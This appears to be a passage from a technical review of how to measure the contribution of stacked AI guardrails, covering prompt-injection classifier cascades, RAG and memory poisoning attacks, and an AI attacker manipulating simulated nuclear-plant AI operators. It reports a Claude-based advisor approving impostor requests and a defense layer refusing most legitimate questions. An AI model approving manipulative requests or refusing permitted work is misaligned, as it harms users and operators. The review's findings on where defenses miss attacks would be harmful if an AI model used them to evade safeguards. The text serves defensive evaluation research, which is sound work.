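A perfect classifier makes 94 correct decisions, only 4 more than one that always returns "malicious". Those 4 are harmless inputs that it lets through, while the other 6 harmless inputs stay blocked whatever it returns. Fail-open deletion leaves 10 correct decisions, so using it as the "off" condition would credit the perfect classifier with 84, even though always returning "malicious" achieves 80 of them.

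The general argument follows the same steps. Let *A* be the set of inputs that a "benign" verdict can release, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş call the admissible set. It contains *h* harmless inputs and *m* attacks.

1. Outside *A*, the system blocks the input whatever the verdict. Two classifiers in the same position can therefore lead to different decisions on at most *h* + *m* inputs.
2. Compared with always answering "malicious", a classifier changes the outcome only by releasing inputs in *A*. Each harmless input released adds a correct decision and each attack released removes one, so the gain is at most *h*.
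3. Compared with always answering "benign", a classifier changes the outcome only by blocking inputs in *A*. By the same reasoning, the gain is at most *m*.
4. The gain over the better of the two constants is therefore at most the smaller of *h* and *m*. In the example, that is 4.

The bound assumes that the release rule uses the classifier's verdict but not its confidence in that verdict. It also assumes that the stage does not affect inputs it never receives, and that the system keeps no memory between inputs.

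For BARBICAN's arbitrator, *m* is 152 and *h* is 0, so even a perfect classifier would have done no better than one that always answers "malicious". The arbitrator received 237 harmless inputs, but the release rules would not have let any of them through.

### Better classifiers in the same position

Repairing the arbitrator tested this prediction. It had been running with a setting meant for a different family of models, which garbled the text before classification. Correcting the setting raised the chance that a random attack would score higher than a random harmless prompt from 0.392, which is worse than guessing, to 0.855. But the gateway as a whole became slightly worse, as 48 decisions worsened and 7 improved.

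This happened because the repaired classifier returned "benign" 2,747 times, up from 1,342. Nearly 97% of the inputs it received were attacks, so even a decent classifier was usually wrong when it returned "benign", and the number of attacks the gateway released rose from 12 to 53.

For the transplant, the researchers used Prompt Guard 2, a stronger public classifier. It correctly labeled 202 harmless inputs "benign", but the gateway released none of them. In the earlier layer that compares meanings, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions, catching more attacks and blocking fewer harmless prompts. The researchers conclude that a classifier's influence depends on its position, not its quality.

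That conclusion needs qualifying because the limit of 152 applies to only one configuration. With Prompt Guard 2 in both positions, the gateway caught only 75.94% of attacks. The earlier layer's new scores met a release condition 735 times, which had never happened in the original gateway, so the arbitrator's wrong "benign" verdicts began to matter. An operator who had removed or neglected the arbitrator's tests as pointless would have been unprepared for this effect of an upgrade elsewhere.

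The concentration of attacks wasn't the only cause. On a separate set of prompts from public collections, only 44% of the inputs that reached the arbitrator were attacks. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labeled 114 of the harmless inputs "benign", but the release rules still blocked all of them.

### How far the result generalizes

BARBICAN is a convenient case for its authors' argument because their group designed the gateway, their generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts, and they chose which interventions to run. They report every run and released the records, so readers can check the figures, but this doesn't show that the gateway is typical.

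They therefore simulated a second cascade from public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 decided the clear cases, and Meta's Llama Guard 3, the arbitrator, judged the rest. Attacks made up 48% of the 3,541 inputs that reached the arbitrator. A "benign" verdict could release 2,009 of these inputs, of which 1,231 were harmless. Llama Guard 3 made 972 more correct decisions than a constant "malicious" verdict and 519 more than a constant "benign" one. The bound on its gain over "benign", the better constant, was 778, so it achieved two-thirds of the possible gain.

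The researchers then changed which inputs reached the arbitrator. Once at least 97% were attacks, no classifier could have beaten the better constant by more than 80 correct decisions in 3,000. ProtectAI v2, the better-performing arbitrator, beat it by 31 to 52, and only after the researchers had adjusted its threshold to that traffic. With ordinary thresholds and the most permissive release rule, both ProtectAI v2 and Llama Guard 3 made several hundred fewer correct decisions than the better constant.

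Deletion doesn't always exaggerate a defense's effect. Fail-open deletion changed more than nine times as many decisions as substitution when the release rule admitted a tenth of the inputs, but fewer than substitution when the rule admitted all of them.

SafeHarness, a defense from another team, is an extreme example of the effect. It calls a language model only after a text pattern has matched, then flags the input if either the pattern or the model has detected an attack, so the model's verdict cannot change whether the input is flagged. The model may still be useful because this stage also rewrites the text that the agent receives, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did not measure.

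The bound is arithmetic and holds wherever its assumptions do. It is much less certain how often real stacks leave a stage so little room. Only seven of the 19 defenses in the researchers' survey route inputs this way, the public cascade is a simulation, and all the tests classify prompts rather than run complete agent tasks.

### A check for verdicts that go nowhere

A stage whose verdicts have no influence can go unnoticed for a long time because the overall figures look stable. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose an automatic check for each new version of a system. The check runs the system once normally and once with every verdict fixed at "benign", then calculates the result of fixing them all at "malicious" by counting every routed input as blocked. It flags the stage unless it does significantly better than both fixed verdicts. If a "benign" verdict can release at least 25 harmless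 inputs, the check also compares the stage with random verdicts.

The researchers tested the check by introducing faults into the public cascade in 42 settings. When they broke the release rule so that a "benign" verdict released nothing, the check detected the fault in all 42. A conventional comparison of overall performance detected it in 20, and monitoring the classifier's accuracy detected it in none, since the classifier was still working. The check was weaker on faults in the classifier itself. When the researchers reversed the classifier's scores, accuracy monitoring detected 36 cases and the check detected 31. The check had also flagged 25 of the 42 settings before any fault was introduced, because the healthy classifier did not clearly beat both constants in those settings. A flag means that the verdicts add little in that position, which may be acceptable if the operator keeps the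 stage as a backup.

The check also revealed that BARBICAN's arbitrator had lost its purpose as the gateway improved. In early versions, the gateway's memory of known attacks contained entries from the test prompts, and a "benign" verdict from the arbitrator could release 3,309 harmless inputs. After the group cleaned the memory, the share of harmless prompts blocked fell from 64.5% to 4.2%, and no harmless inputs remained for the arbitrator to release.

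The paper asks developers to report three things with every ablation of a stage that receives routed inputs:

- the share of attacks among those inputs, the number that a "benign" verdict can release, and how many of those are harmless;
- what happened to the inputs when the stage was off, and which of the system's internal states count as a block;
- the results with the verdict fixed at "malicious" and at "benign", plus a transplant if a stronger classifier exists.

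The two constant runs add little work compared with the confusion they prevent. The request about internal states is easy to overlook, but it matters because BARBICAN has a state between "allow" and "block" that lets a request through with limits. Counting that state as a block removes nearly all of the arbitrator's measured effect.

### Why zero is not a neutral value

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks ran into the same problem earlier. They usually ablate a component by setting its output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the rest of the network. Setting the output to zero therefore doesn't switch the component off, just as a thermometer that reads zero is still indicating freezing weather.

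Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the current input, and only this loss measures what the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or push the network into a state that never occurred in training.

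Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the output with whichever constant does the least damage. This can never give a larger effect than setting the output to zero or to its average, because those are constants too. It also can't give a larger effect than substituting outputs from randomly chosen inputs, because the damage from a random choice is an average over many constants, and the best constant does no more damage than that average.

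The choice of ablation method made a large difference on a sentence-completion task with GPT-2 small, an early language model. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zeroing and 33.0% of the effect of using the average, so most of the component's apparent importance under those two methods came from spoofing.

For a guardrail with only two possible outputs, the same idea means comparing it with the better of two baselines, each of which always gives the same verdict. BARBICAN's original arbitrator made 12 fewer correct decisions than the better baseline.

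The choice of method does not always change the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three kinds of ablation gave the same overall pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model, though the sizes of the effects differed. But two implementations of the same method can give different results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive way of zeroing GPT-2 small's attention heads, the units that move information between words, with a corrected version. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

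### Safety training has no switch

Because a tester can remove safety training only by substituting another model, the result also reflects whatever else differs between the two.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as products with identical weights but different safeguards, so comparing them comes close to an on/off test of those safeguards. But the comparison can also include the behavior of other models. In one audit, Fable ran with classifiers for cyberattacks and handed some flagged conversations to other models, while Mythos ran without either feature. The models that took over were less well aligned, which made Fable's scores slightly worse on several measures.

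Outside evaluators of the earlier Claude Fable 5 faced a related choice when a request was flagged. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, they could count the request as a failure or retry it on Claude Opus 4.8, and retrying it amounts to testing a different system.

Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it uses to measure dangerous capabilities. The version experts tested came from an earlier point in training than the released model. It still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks, and Anthropic says some of its flaws, such as overoptimistic plans, may be more pronounced than in the released model. Anthropic judges that the refusals don't significantly affect its conclusions about capability, which is reasonable for that purpose. The difference between the two models' attack success rates would be harder to defend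 as a measure of safety training, because it would also include the effects of the later training.

Training matched models gives a better comparison. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models trained only for helpfulness with models trained for safety and then helpfulness. The fraction of the safety gain that survives is the gap between these two groups divided by the gap between safety-only and helpfulness-only models. The gain persisted through the later helpfulness training. Models trained in the reverse order behaved much like models trained only for safety. A safety stage's contribution therefore depends on its place in the training sequence, much as a guardrail's depends on its place in a cascade.

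OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares training a model to refuse with a newer method, training it to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. In a controlled comparison, the two methods matched on a yes-or-no safety score. The paper also compares two products. GPT-5, trained by the newer method, scored 0.90, and the older o3 scored 0.85. The product comparison is relevant to a customer choosing a model, but it can't show how much of the 0.05 difference came from the training method, since the two models differ in many other ways.

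Removing a single component from a model doesn't supply the missing "off" state either, because other components can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that a later layer took over part of its role. Such compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that removing a single attention head still had a small but noticeable effect despite the compensation.

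Backups can hide much of a component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads in GPT-2 small that help it complete a sentence with the right name. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Filter F and classifier G hid each other's value in the same way.

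Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of these components push against the main signal all along, so weakening the signal reduces that opposition. They varied the strength of the signal in steps on a true-or-false task in four open models. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 68 responded roughly linearly, 52 of them in opposition to the signal, whereas a dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Under either explanation, removing one component can understate what it was doing.

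Refusal also has this kind of redundancy. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, found features involved in refusal that stayed inactive until others were suppressed. A small effect from disabling one part of a model's refusal mechanism is therefore poor evidence that the part does little, and even weaker evidence about the safety training that produced the whole mechanism.

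## Testing defenses in combination

A backup defense can hide what another defense contributes, so a tester has to remove the two together as well as separately. A factorial design does this by testing all 2ᵏ on/off configurations of *k* defenses.

Many evaluations test only a few of the possible combinations of defenses. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) proposes four defenses for systems in which several AI agents work together, and tests each one alone and then all four together. Using all four cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. Including the undefended system, the paper tests 6 of the 16 possible configurations. It doesn't test pairs or sets of three, so the results can't show which defenses overlap, or whether two would have done nearly as well as four. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat* (2026) compares four versions of an application. One has no defenses, two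 have a single family of defenses each, and the fourth has six measures at once. No version combines the two families without the other measures, so the results can't show how the two work together on their own.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that changing one factor at a time cannot detect interactions. If two defenses stop an attack only when both are on, each will look useless when added alone to an undefended system.

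### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a defense is its effect averaged over every setting of the other defenses. In the invented example from earlier, attacks succeed 80% of the time with no defenses, 20% with filter F or classifier G alone, and 15% with both. F lowers attack success by 60 points when G is off and by 5 when G is on, so its main effect is a reduction of 32.5 points.

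The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 60 − 5 = 55 points. In the notation of potential outcomes, it is

(E[Y(0,0)] − E[Y(1,0)]) − (E[Y(0,1)] − E[Y(1,1)]).

A positive value means each defense achieves less when the other is on, and zero means it achieves the same either way. Swapping F and G does not change the value.

Papers define the interaction differently. Some subtract in the opposite order, which reverses its sign. The statistician Frank Yates, who developed much of the method in the 1930s, took half the difference, which here is 27.5 points. F's two separate effects are then its main effect plus or minus this amount (32.5 + 27.5 = 60 and 32.5 − 27.5 = 5). *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a history of the method in medicine, sets out Yates's definitions for three factors. With three factors,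 each main effect is an average of four separate effects, and a three-way interaction measures how much a two-way interaction changes when the third factor changes.

Interactions are sometimes small. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) compares two ways of repairing faulty code, each with two language models. The better method led by 22.2 points with one model and 18.5 with the other. The main effect is about 20 points and the interaction is under 4, so one number describes the method's advantage fairly well.

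Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a main effect. With 100 independent attempts in each of the invented example's four configurations, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for the main effect and 15 for the interaction. Halving either margin takes four times as many attempts.

### Why the scale matters

If the effects of F and G added up, the two together would remove 120 points and leave an attack success rate of −40%. The measured rate of 15% is 55 points higher, and this difference is another way to calculate the interaction. Because a success rate can't fall below zero, two strong defenses will always show an additive interaction, even if neither affects how the other works.

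A multiplicative comparison avoids this problem. F lets through a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed (20% out of 80%), and so does G. If G also let through a quarter of the attacks that get past F, the rate with both on would be 80% × ¼ × ¼ = 5%. The measured rate is 15%, three times as high, because F and G tend to miss the same attacks. The next section discusses this overlap.

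The two scales can disagree about whether there is any interaction at all.

| Success rate with neither, F, G, both | Additive interaction | Multiplicative prediction for both |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20%, 20%, 15% | 55 points | 5% |
| 80%, 20%, 20%, 5% | 45 points | 5% |
| 80%, 50%, 50%, 20% | 0 points | 31% |

In the middle row, the result with both defenses on exactly matches the multiplicative prediction, but the additive interaction is still 45 points. In the bottom row, each defense removes 30 points whether or not the other is on, yet together they do better than the multiplicative prediction. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses a third scale based on odds and would predict 1.5% with both defenses on in the top row.

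An operator who wants to know how many successful attacks a defense prevents needs the additive scale. The multiplicative scale is better for checking whether two defenses miss the same attacks. Readers can't check a claim that defenses are "synergistic" unless the paper names the scale it used.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, condenses all the configurations into one number per defense. It imagines switching the defenses on one at a time, credits each with the improvement at its turn, and averages over every possible order. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, use it to value jailbreak attacks as material for safety training. For defense *i* among *n* defenses, the formula is

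φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other defenses and v(S) is the fall in attack success when the defenses in S are on. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The add-one-in effect is the term in which S is empty, and the leave-one-out effect is the term in which S contains all the other defenses.

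For F and G, the Shapley values are the 32.5 points each that came earlier from averaging the two orders. They add up to the combined effect of both defenses, 65 points, whereas the add-one-in effects add up to 120 and the leave-one-out effects to 10. (With two defenses the Shapley value equals the main effect. With three or more they can differ, because a main effect gives equal weight to every setting of the other defenses.)

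The division is fair in a precise sense, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a defense, because it averages over situations the operator isn't in. Two extreme cases show how far the average can be from that effect.

| | Redundant defenses | Complementary defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with neither, F, G, both | 80%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 80%, 80%, 80%, 20% |
| Effect of adding either one alone | 60 points | 0 points |
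| Effect of removing either one from the pair | 0 points | 60 points |
| Shapley value of each | 30 points | 30 points |

The redundant defenses catch the same attacks, so each scores zero when a tester removes it alone. Complementary defenses might be a label that marks text from outside the company and a rule that blocks tool calls based on labeled text. Neither works without the other, so removing either one loses the whole benefit, and a leave-one-out table credits each with the full 60 points. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, even though an operator could safely drop one of the redundant defenses but neither of the complementary ones.

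Zhou and colleagues treat dividing credit and choosing the best subset as separate tasks, because the items with the highest individual scores may not form the best group. The chatbot defense by Saleem and colleagues, described earlier, is a real example. The success rates for its eight configurations give Shapley values of 18.1 points for layer 1, 16.5 for layer 2 and 25.5 for layer 3. An operator limited to two layers who relied on these values would choose layers 1 and 3, the same inferior pair they would choose from the single-layer results.

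### A layer that stops attacks by refusing to answer

Yingyan He's 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, reports a full factorial test of three defenses, covering every on/off combination, on an assistant that answers questions about UK building rules. The attacks added documents with false claims to the assistant's library. The retrieval layer drops documents that are missing from an official list, the graph layer checks numbers against a table of correct values, and the generation layer withholds any answer it can't confirm from the cited evidence. Each of the eight configurations received 72 targeted questions, three times each.

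| Layers on | Correct answers | Attack success | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Retrieval | 85.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% |
| Retrieval and generation | 19.4% | 0% | 76.9% |

The retrieval layer raised the share of correct answers by 0.435 when used alone and by 0.148 when added to the generation layer, an interaction of −0.287. The sign is negative because the outcome is now something good. If the configurations are treated as separate samples of 72 questions, the interaction has a 95% margin of error of about 0.17, so it is clearly different from zero. The graph layer's effects were at most 0.028 in either direction, smaller than the variation between repeats of the undefended test.

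Whether the retrieval layer contributed more alone or alongside the generation layer depends on the scale. It doubled the share of correct answers when used alone and quadrupled it when used with the generation layer, so its contribution was larger in combination when measured as a ratio. Few people would prefer that measure, since the quadrupling starts from 4.6%.

The choice of outcome measure matters even more. If the two layers' effects on attack success simply multiplied, the rate with both on would be 0.7%. The measured rate was zero, so the layers look nearly independent. They interact strongly in their effect on correct answers because the generation layer refuses most questions, including many that the retrieval layer has already made safe to answer. Used alone, the generation layer cut accuracy from 89.7% to 15.4% on ordinary questions with no planted documents aimed at them, yet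 it would look effective in a table of attack success rates.

The factorial design isolates a layer's contribution in each of four settings: 0.435 with no other layer, 0.394 with the graph layer, 0.148 with the generation layer and 0.097 with both. No single figure holds in all four, but the thesis goes slightly too far when it concludes that the contribution of each layer "cannot be isolated".

### The same guardrails with two models

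The model behind the guardrails can also be a factor in the design. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put a team of AI operators in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant while an AI attacker sent them messages for up to ten turns. An attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function, so no grader had to interpret text. The researchers varied the starting condition, switched a stack of ten guardrails on or off together, and included or left out an AI safety advisor. For each of two models, they ran about 72 attack sessions in each of the eight combinations.

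| Starting condition | Safety advisor | Effect of guardrails on attack success, GPT-5.4 mini | Effect of guardrails on attack success, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Present | −16.7 points | +9.8 points |
| Steady | Absent | −5.6 points | −4.9 points |
| Accident | Present | −11.1 points | 0 points |
| Accident | Absent | +5.6 points | +3.6 points |
| Average | | −6.9 points | +2.1 points |

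(The paper's text assigns the 11.1-point drop to the accident setting without the advisor, but its table of success rates puts it in the setting with the advisor.)

Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect depends on the model and not on the configuration, but in their own results the direction also changes between configurations for each model. Much of this variation may be chance. If the sessions are independent, the 95% interval for the 16.7-point fall runs from about 7 to 26 points, while the interval for the 9.8-point rise runs from a fall of 6 to a rise of 26. The data therefore support the claim that the guardrails protected GPT-5.4 mini in that setting, but don't establish that they harmed Claude Haiku 4.5.

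The gap between the two models in that setting is 26.5 points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 45, so the guardrails probably worked better with one model than with the other. But this is the most striking of four settings, and the average gap across all four is 9 points, with a margin of more than 10. The researchers used a single random seed and acknowledge that the largest effects need repeating. They also generated new attacks for each model, so some of the gap may reflect chance differences between the attacks. When they replayed 149 recorded sessions instead, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done worse overall in the grid, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 mini.

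One proposed explanation is that the guardrails act on structured requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more of its harmful steps as ordinary prose. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They have better evidence about the advisor. With the guardrails on and the plant steady, adding the advisor cut attack success from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4 mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every member of a team, including the advisor, runs on the same model, so changing the model also changed one of the defenses. In the logs, the Claude-based advisor approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-based one rejected.

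### Thirty-two versions of an agent

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers often add to AI agents: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The experiment measured how well the agents did their tasks, not how safe they were, but the same method can be used to test safety defenses. On 100 questions that require facts from several documents, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with all five components (0.177) than with tools alone (0.233), averaged over ten random seeds. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.102. With the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, the two scores were practically equal.

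Liu also reports that some components change from harmful to helpful depending on which others are on. Adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised it by 0.094. Both figures come from a single seed. The configuration with all four components scored 0.254 on that seed but 0.170 over ten seeds, so most of the apparent reversal may be noise, which will usually produce at least one surprising pair among 32 configurations.

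A regression that ignored interactions predicted the scores of left-out configurations better than one that included all pairwise interactions. Liu concludes from this that developers can assess components independently. However, tool use dominates the results. Configurations with tool use averaged 0.204, compared with 0.043 for those without it, partly because the tool component included the command for submitting an answer. Any regression that accounts for tool use will fit such data well, even if it misses interactions among the other four components.

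The paper's results on a set of math problems also don't support its warning against building a system one component at a time. Liu says this method would stop at tools alone and miss the best combination. But the published accuracy rises from 0.22 with tools to 0.33 with reflection added, and to 0.43 for the best combination, which adds structured reasoning as well. Since each addition improves accuracy, the method would have found that combination. It would fail with the complementary defenses above, where neither defense helps until the other is on.

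### Defenses that interfere with each other

Some interactions between defenses are software faults. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defenses against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records in an agent's long-term memory. The test program combined them by wrapping each defense around the next. The defense that screens memories as the agent retrieves them could then no longer reach the memory store, and it failed on every question.

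Bhowmik noticed the fault because the program crashed, and fixed it before the final measurements. If the program had skipped the screening silently, this defense would have appeared to add nothing to the other three. A tester who finds a surprisingly large interaction should therefore first check the logs to confirm that every defense ran. Bhowmik added an automatic check that each defense had returned one verdict for every item it was supposed to screen. In the repaired system, the two defenses that call a language model used 1.5% and 3.0% extra tokens separately, and the full stack used 4.5%, the sum of the two.

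A defense can also reduce one risk and worsen another. In *From Defender to Devil*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) studied 14 defended models and 12 methods that change the model itself, such as further training or editing its parameters, and measured safety, fairness and privacy before and after. Defenses meant to make a model fairer significantly worsened its privacy, while privacy defenses had little effect on fairness or improved it. Some safety defenses made models refuse direct questions about private data but leak more of it indirectly. An on/off test that measures only attack success would miss these side effects. The study switched on one defense at a time, so it can't show whether adding a privacy defense would undo the privacy damage from a fairness defense.

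Defenses can also make models worse at ordinary work. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested four defenses against prompt injection. All four made models less likely to obey instructions hidden in a text, with average reductions of 24 to 50 points. But they also made models more likely to ignore text they should have processed as data, and one defense increased these failures by up to 42 points.

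### Importance measures in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long used a similar method to measure what pumps, valves and backup generators contribute to safety. A probabilistic risk assessment models how combinations of failures could damage a reactor and calculates the probability of that damage. To rank the components, engineers change the state of one at a time in the model and recalculate the risk.

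| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Risk if the component has failed, minus risk if it works |
| Risk achievement worth | Risk if the component has failed, divided by current risk |
| Risk reduction worth | Current risk, divided by risk if the component never failed |

PTC's *Birnbaum Importance*, a help page for reliability software, defines the measure of that name. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, introduced risk achievement worth, which identifies the components that most need maintenance to keep risk at its present level, and risk reduction worth, which identifies those where an improvement would reduce risk most.

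Risk achievement worth is close to a leave-one-out effect expressed as a ratio. For filter F it is 20% ÷ 15%, or 1.33. Risk reduction worth is similar to the earlier measure of how much a perfect classifier could add in the arbitrator's position. However, a risk assessment accounts for the probability that other components fail, while an ablation usually keeps all the other defenses on.

Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each fails independently with a probability of 1%. The risk of losing cooling is 0.01%. If one pump has failed, the risk rises to 1%. That pump's risk achievement worth is therefore 100, but its Birnbaum importance is only 1 percentage point. If both have failed, the loss of cooling is certain, which is 10,000 times the original risk. Calculating that increase from either single-pump figure requires a model of how the pumps back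 each other up.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), which advises the US nuclear regulator, warned in its letter *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* that a group of components may be significant for risk even if no single member is. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) had already pointed out in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* that the importance of a group has no simple relationship to the importance of its individual components. Anyone who plans to remove several defenses should therefore directly test the effect of removing them together.

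The committee made two more criticisms that apply to AI systems. First, any gap in the underlying assessment affects the importance measures. Leaving out fires or human error distorts the ranking of components, much as an attack set without images would distort a ranking of guardrails. Second, the thresholds for calling a component important are somewhat arbitrary. Some plants used a risk achievement worth of 100 as one threshold and others used different numbers, but these thresholds had no known relation to the actual risk of reactor damage.

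The measures also rest on assumptions that AI defenses can violate. Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, note that engineers had developed them strictly for coherent systems, in which repairing a component can never make the system more likely to fail. If the advisor in the simulated control room did help attackers, that team was not a coherent system. Andrews and Beeson extended Birnbaum's measure to noncoherent systems.

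In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) showed how reliability measures relate to the Shapley value. If components fail one at a time, every order is equally likely, and nobody repairs anything, a component's Shapley value is the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. This interpretation holds only when parts fail in random order, and neither attackers nor operators choose defenses at random. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip also warned against the usual assumption that components fail independently, because one event often disables several at once.

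### Testing a fraction of the combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of defenses, so the number of configurations doubles with each defense added. For the ten guardrails in *NRT-Bench*, that would be 1,024 configurations, or about 74,000 sessions per model with 72 per configuration, for a single starting condition. If attackers adapt to each configuration, the tester would also need new attacks for each one.

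A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the possible on/off configurations. With three defenses, a tester can run four of the eight configurations, either the undefended system and the three pairs, or the three single defenses and the full stack. Either way, each defense is on in two configurations and off in two. Saleem and colleagues ran all eight, so their results show what a tester would have found by running either half.

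| Layer | Main effect from all eight | From no layers and the pairs | From single layers and the full stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 points | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| 2 | 16.0 points | 22.1 points | 9.9 points |
| 3 | 25.0 points | 26.9 points | 23.1 points |

Both halves are about right for layer 1 but badly wrong for layer 2. In the half with the pairs, layer 2 is on whenever exactly one of layers 1 and 3 is on, and off otherwise. The comparison for layer 2 therefore also includes the interaction between layers 1 and 3, and four configurations aren't enough to separate the two effects, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Layer 1 removes an average of 23.8 points when layer 3 is off and 11.5 when it is on. Half of that difference is added to the estimate for layer 2 in one half of the design and subtracted from it in the other. A tester would rank layer 2 above layer 1 using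 only the half with the pairs, but far below it using only the other half.

Testing a larger fraction of the configurations separates more effects. For ten defenses, a standard design with 32 configurations separates main effects from two-way interactions but mixes some of those interactions with each other. A design with 128 configurations separates all the main effects and two-way interactions. Both designs assume that interactions among three or more defenses are negligible, and redundant defenses violate this assumption. If any one of three identical filters cuts attack success from 80% to 20% and adding the others changes nothing, the three-way interaction is 60 percentage points, as large as the effect of one filter alone.

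Tests can also end up less balanced than planned. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) covers 167 configurations of a document-search system with eight design choices. These were enough to estimate every main effect and two-way interaction, and at least one interaction was clearly significant. But some combinations of settings occurred in seven configurations and others in only one, so some estimates are more precise than others.

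A balanced fraction suits a developer who is still deciding what to build, because it estimates average effects over many possible stacks. But it may omit the deployed stack, as the half with the pairs does. An operator who already runs ten defenses can instead test the full stack, the ten stacks with one defense missing, and the 45 with two missing. These 56 configurations would reveal any pair of defenses that back each other up, but not a backup that becomes visible only when a third defense is also missing.

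## Testing whether defenses fail on the same attacks

The usual argument for running several defenses is that their miss rates multiply. If one filter misses 10% of attacks and another also misses 10%, the two together should miss 1%, and a third similar filter should cut that to 0.1%. The rates multiply this way only if the misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next.

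For two defenses that receive the same attacks and miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of them, the fraction that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two defenses miss exactly the same attacks. With two miss rates of 10% and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 0.09, and the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The pair misses 5.5% of attacks instead of 1%, because an attack that gets past the first defense has a 55% chance of getting past the second.

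For filter F and classifier G in the earlier invented example, ρ is 0.67 among the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Because their failures overlap, the pair let through three times as many attacks as we would predict by multiplying their individual miss rates.

A low correlation ρ doesn't prove that two defenses catch each other's misses, because the maximum ρ depends on their miss rates. If one defense misses 3% of attacks and the other misses 72%, ρ can't exceed about 0.11, even if every attack that gets past the stronger defense also gets past the weaker one.

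### Common causes in machines and software

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when a shared cause makes several components fail. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy. The nuclear industry led the work on modeling them, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975.

A simple model uses one number, the beta factor β, which is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backup. If β is 10% for the previous section's two cooling pumps, which each have a 1% chance of failing, there is a 0.1% chance that a shared cause disables both. Separate causes add about 0.008%, so the risk of losing both is about eleven times the 0.01% it would be if the pumps failed independently. For two equally reliable components that rarely fail, β and ρ are nearly equal.

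Joint failures are usually too rare to count, so engineers often estimate β from a checklist about a system's design and operation. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts this approach to software failures in digital control systems.

Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so some engineers had separate teams write the same program and compared the outputs, as Airbus did for the flap controls of its A310. They assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs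 and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

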